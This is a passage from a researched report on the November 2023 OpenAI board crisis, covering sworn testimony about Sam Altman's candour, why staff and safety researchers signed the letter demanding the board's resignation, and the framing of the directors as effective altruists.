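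These admissions weaken some parts of the case more than others. The stories about Y Combinator and Stripe were hearsay, and the directors should have checked them or left them out. The GPT-4 Turbo allegation has held up better, because Murati later confirmed under oath what Altman had said to her. Sutskever told Eddy he had learned nothing since then that changed his view of that episode. Toner and McCauley knew about ChatGPT and the GPT-4 features without the memo, because they were on the board when those things happened.

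Sutskever's financial interests also count in favour of his testimony. He still owned shares in OpenAI worth billions of dollars, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, so calling its chief executive a liar in court did not obviously benefit him. But he had by then started a competing company, and he had his own reputation to protect after changing sides.

A better investigation might have given the directors several named employees who could support the allegations, and an answer for staff who wanted to know what Altman had done. It would also have let Altman reply before he lost his job. It probably would not have found proof of a crime or of one enormous lie, because the directors were not alleging either.

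### What Altman and Murati say

Altman has never accepted the directors' account. When he testified on 12 May 2026, Molo told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all said under oath that he had lied to or misled people. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to another article in The Mendocino Voice (2026). In testimony quoted by California Insider, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

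Molo also asked Altman whether he always told the truth. Altman said he typically did, though he had told the occasional lie, the Daily Journal reported. Most people could say the same, so his answer does not help much in deciding whether he lied to the board.

His denial is mainly about intent, which makes it difficult to test. He could have left the directors uninformed about ChatGPT, or told Murati something false about the lawyers, without meaning to deceive anyone. The directors thought his intentions mattered less than whether they could rely on him. Toner said that being unable to believe what the chief executive tells them is "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board". On this view, enough misunderstandings would justify a dismissal almost as well as lies would. Altman's supporters can answer that the directors shared responsibility for any misunderstandings and had done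 little to clear them up.

Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, told the court that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". Taylor's testimony is first-hand, but it concerns a later period, and Altman had proposed him for the board. Murati, who worked under Altman until 2024, testified that after his return he still delayed decisions, avoided controversial ones, and told people what they wanted to hear.

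Her testimony is the most awkward for both sides. She said that Altman had undermined her, pitted executives against one another and at times deceived her. Her main concern was that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. She told the New Yorker that everything she had shared with the board was accurate. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She thought that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust, and that by firing him it had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

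A senior manager can think both that her boss is often dishonest and that removing him overnight will wreck the company. But Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". Either she was more open to the idea than she later suggested, or Sutskever mistook her complaints for agreement. If he did, so did the other directors, who made her interim chief executive, apparently expecting her to support them.

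### Explanations from outside

The first popular explanation was that something in OpenAI's laboratory had frightened Sutskever. In November, Fortune (2023) reported that Musk wanted to know what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman. News stories that month claimed that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a possible breakthrough, and people linked the warning to a research project called Q*. This explanation appealed to people who already expected a sudden leap in AI, and it offered a respectable reason for the secrecy.

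The theory that a frightening discovery prompted the firing has not lasted. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Murati as interim chief executive, denied at the time that a specific dispute about safety was behind it. In May 2024 Toner rejected the suggestion that a technical advance had alarmed the directors. She said under oath that no single action had led to the decision. No director has mentioned a frightening discovery in public testimony about their reasons. If one had been important, Sutskever could have said so when Musk's lawyers questioned him, and they would have welcomed it.

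Safety played a part in the dispute, though Shear's denial is sometimes taken to mean otherwise. The directors thought Altman had misled people about safety reviews, and that this would matter more as the technology improved, but they and Altman were not at odds over the release of any particular model. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

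Farrow and Marantz added a second witness from inside OpenAI, Amodei, who had reached a similar conclusion years earlier. Amodei now runs a competitor and has obvious reasons to think badly of Altman, but he wrote many of his notes while he was still at OpenAI. He and Sutskever had not been allies there. Sutskever had thought Amodei's demands unreasonable, and Amodei had once stayed only on the promise that Sutskever would not be in charge. Their shared distrust of Altman is therefore harder to explain as the complaint of one faction.

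Whether the trouble lay in Altman's character or in the job matters to people deciding whether to work with AI companies. If it was Altman, a safety researcher might do well at a company with a different leader. Amodei and the others who left to found Anthropic had made that bet. Sutskever was more pessimistic in his deposition. He expected that, with very few exceptions, the people who end up in charge of AGI will be very good at handling power, and that choosing between them will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get into that position, but worth trying.

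In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, asked whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone about releasing a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack, and argued for outside review of such decisions. His argument does not depend on proving that Altman lied, since it would also apply to an honest chief executive with poor judgement. The events of November 2023 give it some support, because the only people with the formal power to review Altman's decisions had been relying on him for much of their information.

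### Musk v. Altman

Most of the sworn evidence about the board crisis comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in August 2024 over a different matter. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a business and enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked for up to $150 billion to be paid to OpenAI's charity and for Altman and Brockman to be removed from their posts. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a commercial arm himself and was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

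The firing mattered to Musk's case mainly as evidence of Altman's character. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear former colleagues call Altman dishonest, while OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show that the old board had been careless. Each side chose its questions and exhibits to serve these aims, not to give a balanced history of November 2023. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the central issue as whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control.

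The jury did not answer that question. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said they would appeal.

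OpenAI won without the jurors having to decide whether it had betrayed its charitable purpose. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had assisted in a breach, or whether Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away OpenAI's employees, as OpenAI argued in its defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

The verdict is even less informative about the firing. The jurors concluded that Musk knew before August 2021, more than three years before he sued, about the conduct he complained of. Toner had not joined the board by then, and ChatGPT did not exist. The jurors heard days of testimony about whether Altman told the truth, but they could reach their decision without deciding whether to believe any of it.

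## Why safety researchers signed the staff letter

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees sent the directors a letter demanding that the whole board resign, including the two members with ties to AI safety. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers signed it. Outsiders who shared their worries about advanced AI asked why anyone who had joined OpenAI for its mission would help remove the directors responsible for enforcing it. The signers could have had several reasons, most of which did not require trusting Altman.

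### The demands and the count

The employees complained mainly about the directors' competence. Silicon Republic reported their claim that the board had undermined the company and its mission by the way it dismissed Altman and demoted Brockman. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reprinted their account of the weekend's negotiations. They said OpenAI's executives had suggested that the directors resign in favour of "a qualified board" and had worked around the clock to find a settlement, but the directors had instead replaced Murati within two days of their first decision. According to FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, the signers said they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees".

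Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the demands at the end of the letter. The employees wanted every director to resign, Altman and Brockman to return, and the board to appoint two new "lead independent directors, such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Otherwise, they threatened to join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them that it had a job for each of them. Signing did not oblige anyone to leave. The letter said that the signers "may choose to resign", although another sentence said they would take this step "imminently".

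The number of signatures grew all day. FOX Business obtained a copy with more than 500, out of about 770 employees. The Decoder (2023) reported a count of about 650 from Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, and a later count of 730 from a colleague, Will Depue. Silicon Republic found only 599 names on a published copy when about 700 people had signed.

Press reports give different final counts of the letter's signatures, including 738 and 745. The best supported is 747 of 770 employees by the end of Monday, reported in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), because it is the highest and comes with a time. The lower figures are probably earlier counts of the same list. Most outlets also put the staff at 770, while Fortune gave 750. On these numbers, 97 percent of employees signed and 23 did not, though a few more may have signed on Tuesday.

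### Who signed and who did not

Given the number of signatures, some safety researchers must have signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety before a wave of departures in 2024. Even if all 23 people who did not sign were from this group, at least seven of its members must have signed.

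The best-known safety researchers were divided over the letter. Ilya Sutskever signed it, but Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, did not. OpenAI had set up the team that July to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

OpenAI's safety staff were probably slower to sign the letter than the rest of the company, and perhaps less willing. A published list of signatories had 702 names, or 91 percent of all employees. Nine people who wrote an OpenAI paper on automated interpretability, a method that uses one AI model to explain the inner workings of another, still worked at the company. Five were on the list: Sutskever, Steven Bills, Gabriel Goh, Dan Mossing and Henk Tillman. Leike, Leo Gao, William Saunders and Jeff Wu were not. If each of the nine had been as likely to sign as any other employee, and had decided independently, the chance of four or more being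 missing would have been about 1 in 200. But people who write a paper together also talk to one another, so they may not have decided independently, and about 45 more employees signed after the list came out, possibly including some of the four.

Some employees who did not sign the letter still thought the board should resign. Leike said so publicly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the first members of the Superalignment team, explained his position in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had not signed, "despite pressure to do so", and named Leike and Andrej Karpathy as the most senior of the few others who had not. But he said that by Monday morning he too thought the directors should probably resign, because they had lost too much of the employees' trust.

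Aschenbrenner objected that the employees had not called for an independent board in the letter. They did ask for two "lead independent directors", so he presumably meant that this was too weak. They suggested two people, including Taylor, and set no conditions for the rest of the board. McCauley later testified that when OpenAI had previously considered Taylor for a seat, she had worried that he was too deferential to Altman.

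Signing the letter meant agreeing that the directors should leave, that Altman should return, and that the signer might otherwise go to Microsoft. Employees could not endorse only some of these positions. Aschenbrenner and Leike both agreed that the directors should leave, but neither signed.

### "Consistent with the mission"

The letter accused the directors of telling OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Toner had made the remark, and some employees and many outsiders repeated it as proof that she was a fanatic.

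She had made the remark in answer to the executives' argument that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and so defeat its mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled that her wording was even more direct than his paraphrase, but nothing in his account suggests that she was announcing a plan. The executives had heard the whole exchange, but most of the staff read only her reply, in the letter asking for her resignation.

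Toner had a good basis for the principle. The mission in OpenAI's charter is to develop AGI in a way that "benefits all of humanity", and the company was a means to that end. The nonprofit board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, or even its survival. Nearly everyone who signed the letter had also signed OpenAI's agreement that the charter "always comes first" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). They had therefore accepted the premise of the remark that offended them.

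It was harder to show that the principle applied that weekend. Destroying OpenAI would serve the mission only if something better, or at least less dangerous, followed. By Monday, the same work would probably continue at Microsoft, without a charity in control. A safety researcher could accept everything in the charter and still think Toner was wrong about this case, as Sutskever did.

Toner's remark did so much damage partly because the directors had said little else. An internal memo had ruled out "malfeasance" as the reason for the firing, so employees knew that Altman had probably not committed a crime, but not what he had done. The remark was the closest thing to an explanation that many of them saw. To someone who had spent years at the company, it could easily sound as if a director did not care whether their work survived.

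### Reasons for signing

The board's silence probably affected safety researchers more than most employees, because some of them, unlike many of their colleagues, would have been willing to listen to a case against Altman. At Friday's staff meeting, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", and some suspected a quarrel over safety. But the directors never publicly said that safety was involved, and they didn't share Sutskever's memo. A researcher who might have defended the board had no evidence to show a sceptical colleague. Aschenbrenner's account supports this explanation, since he gave the loss of trust as his reason for wanting the directors to go.

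Sutskever's own reason for signing was fear that the company would be destroyed, and safety researchers had particular cause to share it. They needed access to the most advanced models and a great deal of computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power, and Aschenbrenner said that many people had joined because of this promise. It would not have bound Microsoft. If most of the engineers left, anyone who stayed to do safety work would have had no new models to work on, while those who followed Altman would have had to negotiate for resources again. Altman's return was the only outcome on offer that kept the team and its promise in one place. (OpenAI did not keep the promise, according to Aschenbrenner, but nobody could have known that in November.)

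The directors also took the danger of collapse seriously. Toner said the board could either undo the firing, which she called "Control Z", or see the company fall apart.

Money was another reason. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and many employees expected to sell millions of dollars' worth. Within hours of the firing, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go through only if Altman came back. The sale went ahead after he returned.

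The sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. Microsoft's offer to match their pay and shares explains why they would threaten to follow him elsewhere. After that offer, an employee who cared only about money would do well if Altman returned, tolerably well if everyone moved, and badly only by staying at OpenAI while the others left.

It is hard to tell how much this mattered to the safety staff. Few people would admit to having signed for the money, and Sutskever denied worrying about his shares. Aschenbrenner's case partly fits the theory. He had joined only that year and did not yet fully own any shares, so he had nothing to sell to Thrive. But when he left, he turned down close to $1 million in shares because OpenAI wanted him to sign an agreement in return. He might well have refused to sign the letter even if he had stood to lose a lot of money.

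There is better evidence that colleagues pressed people to sign. Some employees who hesitated received pleading calls and messages. Brockman's wife, Anna, approached Sutskever at the office and begged him to reconsider, telling him he was a good person and could fix this. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Her testimony was secondhand, so it is weaker evidence than Aschenbrenner's statement that he was under pressure himself.

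Employees could feel pressure to sign even if nobody told them to. Murati's name was at the top of the letter and other managers had signed, so many employees were deciding whether to refuse something their own boss had endorsed. The names were also public, so if Altman returned, he and everyone else could identify the very few employees who still hadn't signed by Monday night.

Finally, some safety people sincerely wanted Altman back, or at least thought the board had treated him badly. The clearest example is Aleksander Mądry, who ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, which was responsible for preventing severe risks such as AI systems that copy themselves. He was one of the first to resign, within hours of the firing. He could hardly have been following the crowd, because there was not yet a staff letter to sign or a job offer from Microsoft.

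Altman was popular partly because of how OpenAI hired. He has said that he approves every new employee himself, so people who disliked his plans for the company were less likely to work there. Speaking to Goldman about OpenAI's race to build AGI, Kokotajlo said that the majority's opinion and people's incentives shape "what's considered a reasonable view at the company". The same is probably true of the letter. Some people who sincerely supported Altman might have thought differently if half the staff had wanted him gone.

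### The choice facing a researcher who doubted Altman

By Monday afternoon, when 700 of her colleagues had signed, a Superalignment team member who distrusted Altman would have known that her own signature would not decide whether the directors gave in. If they did, Altman would return whether or not she had signed, and he might notice if she hadn't. If they refused and her colleagues carried out their threat to leave, she could stay at a company that had lost most of its engineers, where her shares would be worth little and there would not be much left to make safe. Or she could go to Microsoft with the others, even if she hadn't signed.

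A safety researcher's decision about leaving depends on what she expects her colleagues to do. Suppose she values working at an intact OpenAI without Altman at 100, working under him at Microsoft at 50, and staying at an almost empty OpenAI at zero. If q is the probability she gives to most of her colleagues leaving, staying is worth 100 × (1 − q) to her, so she should leave once q is above one half. If she thinks so badly of Altman that working under him is worth only 20, she should still leave once q is above 80 percent. With 700 signatures on the letter and a job available to everyone at Microsoft, she could reasonably put q higher than that. She needs even less persuasion to sign the letter than to leave, because signing doesn't commit her to anything.

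The situation resembles a run on a bank, in which customers who would happily leave their money in the bank withdraw it because they expect everyone else to. Our researcher would likewise be glad to stay if she could count on her colleagues staying too. Some commentators compared her position to the prisoner's dilemma, but that fits less well, because in this standard problem from game theory each person does best by betraying the others, whatever the others do. Here, either staying or leaving can sustain itself, depending on what people expect their colleagues to do. The first resignations, Microsoft's offer and the rising count of signatures all made people expect an exodus, and the directors did little to change that expectation.

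The 97 percent figure therefore reveals less about Altman than his supporters sometimes suggest. A signature shows that an employee preferred his return to the likely alternative, which by Monday was the end of OpenAI as they knew it. It does not show that they thought him honest or careful about safety, or that they would have opposed his removal if the board had prepared it properly. Murati signed even though she had supplied much of the evidence against him. The earliest signatures are somewhat more informative than later ones, because the first few hundred people could not be sure the rest would join them.

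A refusal to sign is more informative than a signature, since refusing could be risky. But it is mainly evidence of doubts about Altman or the letter, and only weak evidence of support for the directors.

### Later accounts

Aschenbrenner did not regret refusing to sign the letter, though it may have counted against him. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that, in meetings before the firing, a lawyer asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI gave other reasons for firing him, chiefly that he had leaked a document, which he disputes. The company was still interested in his conduct during the crisis months later, but the lawyer's questions do not show that it fired him over the letter.

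The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more suspicious in *OpenAI #8*. He thought Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign looked like part of the reason for his dismissal, and pointed out how many others who had not signed were gone within six months, including Leike and Karpathy. But safety researchers were leaving OpenAI in large numbers anyway. By Kokotajlo's count, only about 16 of the original 30 or so remained in August 2024. Those who had left included Bills, who had signed, and Wu, who was not on the list of 702. Showing that OpenAI punished people for refusing would require evidence that they left at a higher rate than signers in similar jobs, and the group is too small to say much about that.

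Kokotajlo instead regretted not leaving OpenAI before the crisis. He told Goldman that he had already started to think about leaving by then, and that "in retrospect, I should have just done it". The crisis "sort of sealed the deal" for him, because it seemed to him that Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power ever since. He did not regret joining OpenAI, where he thought he had learned a lot and probably made a positive difference. He stayed for about five months after Altman's return.

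## The portrayal of the board members as effective altruists

While OpenAI's employees were signing the letter, people outside the company were coming to believe that effective altruists on the board had staged a coup. The label "effective altruist" fits Toner and McCauley reasonably well, but there is very little evidence that it fits D'Angelo or Sutskever, and the two women could not have dismissed Altman without them. The story spread faster than anyone could check it, and it hurt the reputation of effective altruism (EA) and of AI safety people in general.

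### How the story spread

Employees were talking about a "coup" from the first day, but the accounts of what they said don't mention EA. People on X linked the alleged coup to EA within a day or two, and nobody has established who did so first. Effective altruists unintentionally helped them make the connection. A member of the movement's online forum who posted the news pointed out that two of the four remaining directors had ties to EA, and comments from that discussion soon spread on X.

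Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was one of the first prominent people to use the label. "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", he wrote, the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. ("Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for people who want AI to develop more slowly.) On the Monday morning, *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) quoted him and the technology writer James Ball, who had begun a critique of OpenAI's structure with the heading "It all starts with effective altruism".

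Armstrong had qualified his claim with an "if", but Vinod Khosla, who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, did not qualify his. In an opinion piece for the technology news site The Information, Khosla wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and its misapplication, could have delayed benefits such as free doctors and nearly free tutors for everyone. He used the word again in December, when he said that misinformed directors had been "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions", according to Fortune (2023).

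Altman's advisers took up the same explanation. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist who was helping him by phone and video, has insisted that rogue effective altruists orchestrated the firing. Lehane urged Altman to campaign aggressively on social media. Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb, passed criticism of the board to the journalist Kara Swisher. The investor Ron Conway told the Washington Post that a "rogue board of directors" had mistreated Altman. All three supported Altman in the dispute over his job, and the directors gave them almost no facts to rebut.

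Reid Hoffman probably came to the idea more innocently. He had left OpenAI's board that spring but was still an investor in the company and a director of Microsoft. When Nadella couldn't get an explanation from the directors, Hoffman called around to find out whether Altman had committed a clear offence, such as embezzlement or sexual harassment, but found nothing. He told Nadella that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness". He was milder in public, where he called the firing "a failure of board governance" in December.

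Official statements had encouraged this kind of guessing. Sutskever told the staff that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity, which some of them took as a hint about safety. Then Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to employees that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in OpenAI's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". Shear also denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the cause. Taken literally, these denials counted against the EA story, since effective altruists would presumably have removed Altman over safety. But the denials made a hidden motive seem more likely, because they ruled out most of the usual reasons for dismissing a chief executive. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* argued that by staying silent the directors had let Altman become "the protagonist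 and hero of this story".

The press was at first more careful than the investors, but only briefly. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (19 November 2023) said the reasons for the firing were unclear but presented it as part of a fight between "doomers and boomers". The New York Times described Toner and McCauley as having ties to EA and to the Rationalists, an overlapping community that fears AI could one day destroy humanity. *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quoted that description. *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, published by Spiked on 26 November 2023, compared EA with the conspiracy theory QAnon.

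Toner gave her first interview about the firing on 7 December, after the coup story had had nearly three weeks to spread. According to Fortune (2023), she told the Wall Street Journal that the directors had wanted "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", and accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her bring Altman back.

### The shadow of FTX

Two years before the crisis, calling a director an effective altruist might have sounded like a compliment, or meant nothing to most readers. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known effective altruist and had said he was getting rich to give the money away, but he had defrauded his customers of billions of dollars. A jury convicted him shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

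After FTX, effective altruists were accused of being willing to break ordinary rules for an enormous future benefit, and of being unable to run anything large. Both accusations were easy to make against directors who had fired a popular chief executive overnight and would not say why. Roberts opened his article by noting the coincidence that start-ups founded by men named Sam had imploded two Novembers in a row. He said that the two men were wildly different and that it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed to OpenAI's troubles, but he expected the affair to make the movement even less popular.

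OpenAI's executives were worried about being associated with effective altruism before anyone blamed the movement for the firing. The company had told the news site VentureBeat that none of its directors were effective altruists, in a statement that Gizmodo later quoted. Two days before the firing, executives on a Slack channel that included Sutskever discussed their fear that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". One wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence", meaning that it should distance itself further from the movement. Altman was trying to get Toner off the board at about the same time.

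This conversation can hardly have been the main reason Sutskever turned against Altman, because he had long wanted Altman gone and had been in secret discussions with the independent directors for weeks. Some people who followed the crisis closely nevertheless concluded that it had turned him against Altman by showing him the real reason for the campaign against Toner.

The comparison with FTX can also be used in the board members' defence. Lovely, in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, recalled that in April 2018 a group of employees with EA sympathies tried to force Bankman-Fried out of Alameda Research, his trading firm, because of his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They lacked the power to remove him, so they resigned together. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Bankman-Fried was a trustee of the American branch, but he stayed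 on its board until 2019. People in the movement had trusted a charismatic founder for too long, whereas Toner and McCauley were being compared to Bankman-Fried's circle for acting against a founder they thought was dishonest. Likening Altman to Bankman-Fried is imperfect, since nobody has accused Altman of defrauding customers, but it fits the facts of November 2023 better than the critics' comparison does.

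### The four directors

Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and held the board seat that came with its 2017 grant. McCauley was on the board of the British arm of Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for several of the movement's organisations. Lovely searched the EA forum and found Toner's name 87 times and McCauley's 24. He called OpenAI's earlier denial "bullshit". The denial is hard to defend, and at best it was true in the narrow sense that neither woman may have called herself an effective altruist.

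Lovely did not find D'Angelo's name on the forum at all. He was checking an article in Semafor, which had claimed that D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley all had "deep ties" to EA. Semafor's evidence about D'Angelo was that he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy, that he was a director of Moskovitz's company Asana, and that he had voiced similar concerns about AI. None of the long-time effective altruists whom Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of them. By Semafor's standard, OpenAI had closer ties to the movement than D'Angelo did, because it had accepted $30 million from Moskovitz's foundation. (Lovely also noted that Semafor brought up Bankman-Fried without mentioning that he had supplied $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch.)

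D'Angelo had his own reasons to distrust Altman. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo should probably step down because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company Quora had a product, Poe, that gave users access to language models from OpenAI and its competitors. According to Toner's deposition, quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), the directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own advanced models would disqualify someone, and Quora trained none. Brockman then offered a different reason for removing him. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse because D'Angelo had become a more active director.

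D'Angelo also learned from other investors and founders at a dinner that people had questions about OpenAI's start-up fund. He emailed the board, and the directors discovered that Altman owned the fund. Altman had not told them, although he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. A businessman with no interest in EA could easily have found this alarming. D'Angelo was also the only one of the four to keep his seat, which would be odd if Altman's side had thought he was part of an EA plot.

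The case for calling Sutskever an effective altruist rests on his opinions. Roberts was unsure whether he belonged to the movement, but repeated The Atlantic's reports that he had led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that did not share human aims. Semafor called his views "generally sympathetic to EA". Lovely replied that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had also worried about superhuman machines, and that nobody counts them as effective altruists.

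Sutskever's testimony makes a secret alliance even less likely. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had only "vague knowledge" that Toner had once been connected with Open Philanthropy. Before he talked to her about Altman's management, he had not been in touch with her or McCauley very often in 2023. He had once supported Toner's removal from the board.

Sutskever and D'Angelo also seem to have done much of the early work. Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman, according to the trial notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Toner has an interest in saying this, but Sutskever's account is compatible with hers, and he thought D'Angelo had most likely been the one who then asked him for the memo. This suggests that the process began with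 a board member from outside the effective altruism movement rather than with the effective altruists on the board.

There was, however, a real disagreement about who should govern OpenAI. Before the firing, the board had been trying to add members. Heath lists four AI safety experts it considered: Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. Toner testified that Altman stalled and contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding a safety specialist. He generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups instead.

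Altman could reasonably have seen such candidates as coming from the same circle as Karnofsky and Toner. Christiano, for example, had been Karnofsky's housemate. But people outside effective altruism could also want a safety expert on the board of a charity whose purpose is safe AGI. In her deposition, McCauley accepted that the failure to appoint one was among six incidents behind the decision to fire Altman. The other five concerned things he had misreported or not told the board.

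### Anthropic

OpenAI's lawyers returned to the subject in October 2025, when Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever. She asked him about a chain of connections from Toner to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky, Karnofsky's wife Daniela Amodei, and Daniela's brother Dario. Sutskever believed that Karnofsky had also been associated with Anthropic at some point. Eddy then asked about Toner's paper praising Anthropic. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questions were a waste of time.

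The links are real and were public. Open Philanthropy disclosed the couple's engagement in 2017, and OpenAI mentioned Toner's time at the foundation when it announced her appointment. Spiked reported the marriage within days of the crisis. These links make it plausible that Toner knew and respected people close to Anthropic, but they do not show that any of those people influenced her vote. When Eddy asked whether Anthropic had contacted any of the directors in November 2023, Sutskever said that he had heard speculation but nothing definitive.

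He then told her about the weekend call in which the directors and Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger. This call is the best evidence for a factional reading, because the directors went beyond knowing people at Anthropic and talked to them about taking over OpenAI. The Information pointed out that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of the company he had left in 2020. Employees who had spent nearly three years competing with Anthropic might well have seen this as the losers of an old quarrel coming back to take the company.

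Toner disputed Sutskever's account soon after the transcript became public. "This part is false," she wrote in a post that Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* reproduces. She said she was not the one who made the call happen, and she disagreed with his recollection that the other directors had supported a merger.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Marketing AI Institute reported that Sutskever had identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but he had testified that he did not know which side made the first approach. He remembered only that she told the other directors about the proposal, which is consistent with her denial that she arranged the call. Sutskever and Toner do disagree about whether the other directors, and Toner above all, favoured the idea. But when Eddy pressed him on this, Sutskever said only that none of them had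 been "unsupportive", and he could not remember for certain whether anyone had argued for the merger. Neither memory deserves much confidence without notes or a third witness, because Sutskever was describing the mood of a call held two years earlier, during a very stressful weekend, and Toner was defending herself against an embarrassing story.

The timing of the call is evidence against a plot. By all accounts it took place after the firing, and neither of the interim chief executives the directors appointed came from Anthropic. People who had removed Altman in order to give OpenAI to the Amodeis would surely have spoken to them first, and would have learned about the practical obstacles that ended the talks almost at once. The directors were more likely running out of people who could lead the company. Even if Sutskever remembered the mood correctly, he included D'Angelo among those who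 did not object, and D'Angelo had no known loyalty to EA or Anthropic.

### The argument among effective altruists

Effective altruists knew no more about the directors' reasons than anyone else, and they argued about the firing for days on their forum. One member called it a disaster and begged anyone who knew Toner or McCauley to ask them to explain themselves, or to step down if they had made a mistake. The member argued that effective altruists were supposed to be better than charities that make bad decisions and never give reasons, and compared the affair to FTX, as another case of effective altruists getting control over billions of dollars and using it irresponsibly.

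Others answered that Sutskever had probably started the effort to remove Altman, and that the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its market value. One of them argued that OpenAI's unusual board had reassured people who might otherwise have distrusted a company racing to build AGI. If the directors no longer trusted Altman, leaving him in place would have meant continuing to vouch for him. On this view, Toner and McCauley had at least tried to withdraw the endorsement that critics of the 2017 grant had complained about.

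Lovely also thought it a stretch to blame EA for how the board had handled the firing. Two of the four directors who voted for it had co-founded companies worth billions of dollars and held senior posts in them, so the inexperience of a few effective altruists could not fully explain the board's conduct. He did think the movement needed more respect for experience, and that it put too much faith in heroic individuals and too little in institutions. But OpenAI's board was itself an institution, and it had not withstood what he called "a charismatic founder backed by a nearly $3 trillion company".

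Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, drew a similar lesson about power. According to DailyAI, he said that the board held power on paper, as Altman had presented it, but that in practice much of it seemed to belong to "Altman personally, and the employees and Microsoft". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent backer of the movement, told Semafor that he now questioned the merits of running companies this way. A forum member complained that Semafor had presented this as a turn against EA, when Tallinn had only said that such arrangements were not enough.

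For people deciding whether to work with AI companies, the most searching criticism concerned the years before the firing. One forum member argued that the movement had tried to "play politics" with Altman by giving him money and credibility in return for a board seat, without good grounds for trusting him, and then mostly refraining from criticising OpenAI in public. Toner had even apologised to the board over the mild criticism in her paper. After all this caution, the directors attacked Altman without warning. The forum member could not decide whether effective altruists should play politics better or stop playing and be more principled. Another member speculated that the defeat might prove useful if influencing companies from inside had been the wrong strategy all along, because effective altruists would now have to oppose them openly and might find that the public agreed. Many independent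 safety people had favoured open opposition for years.

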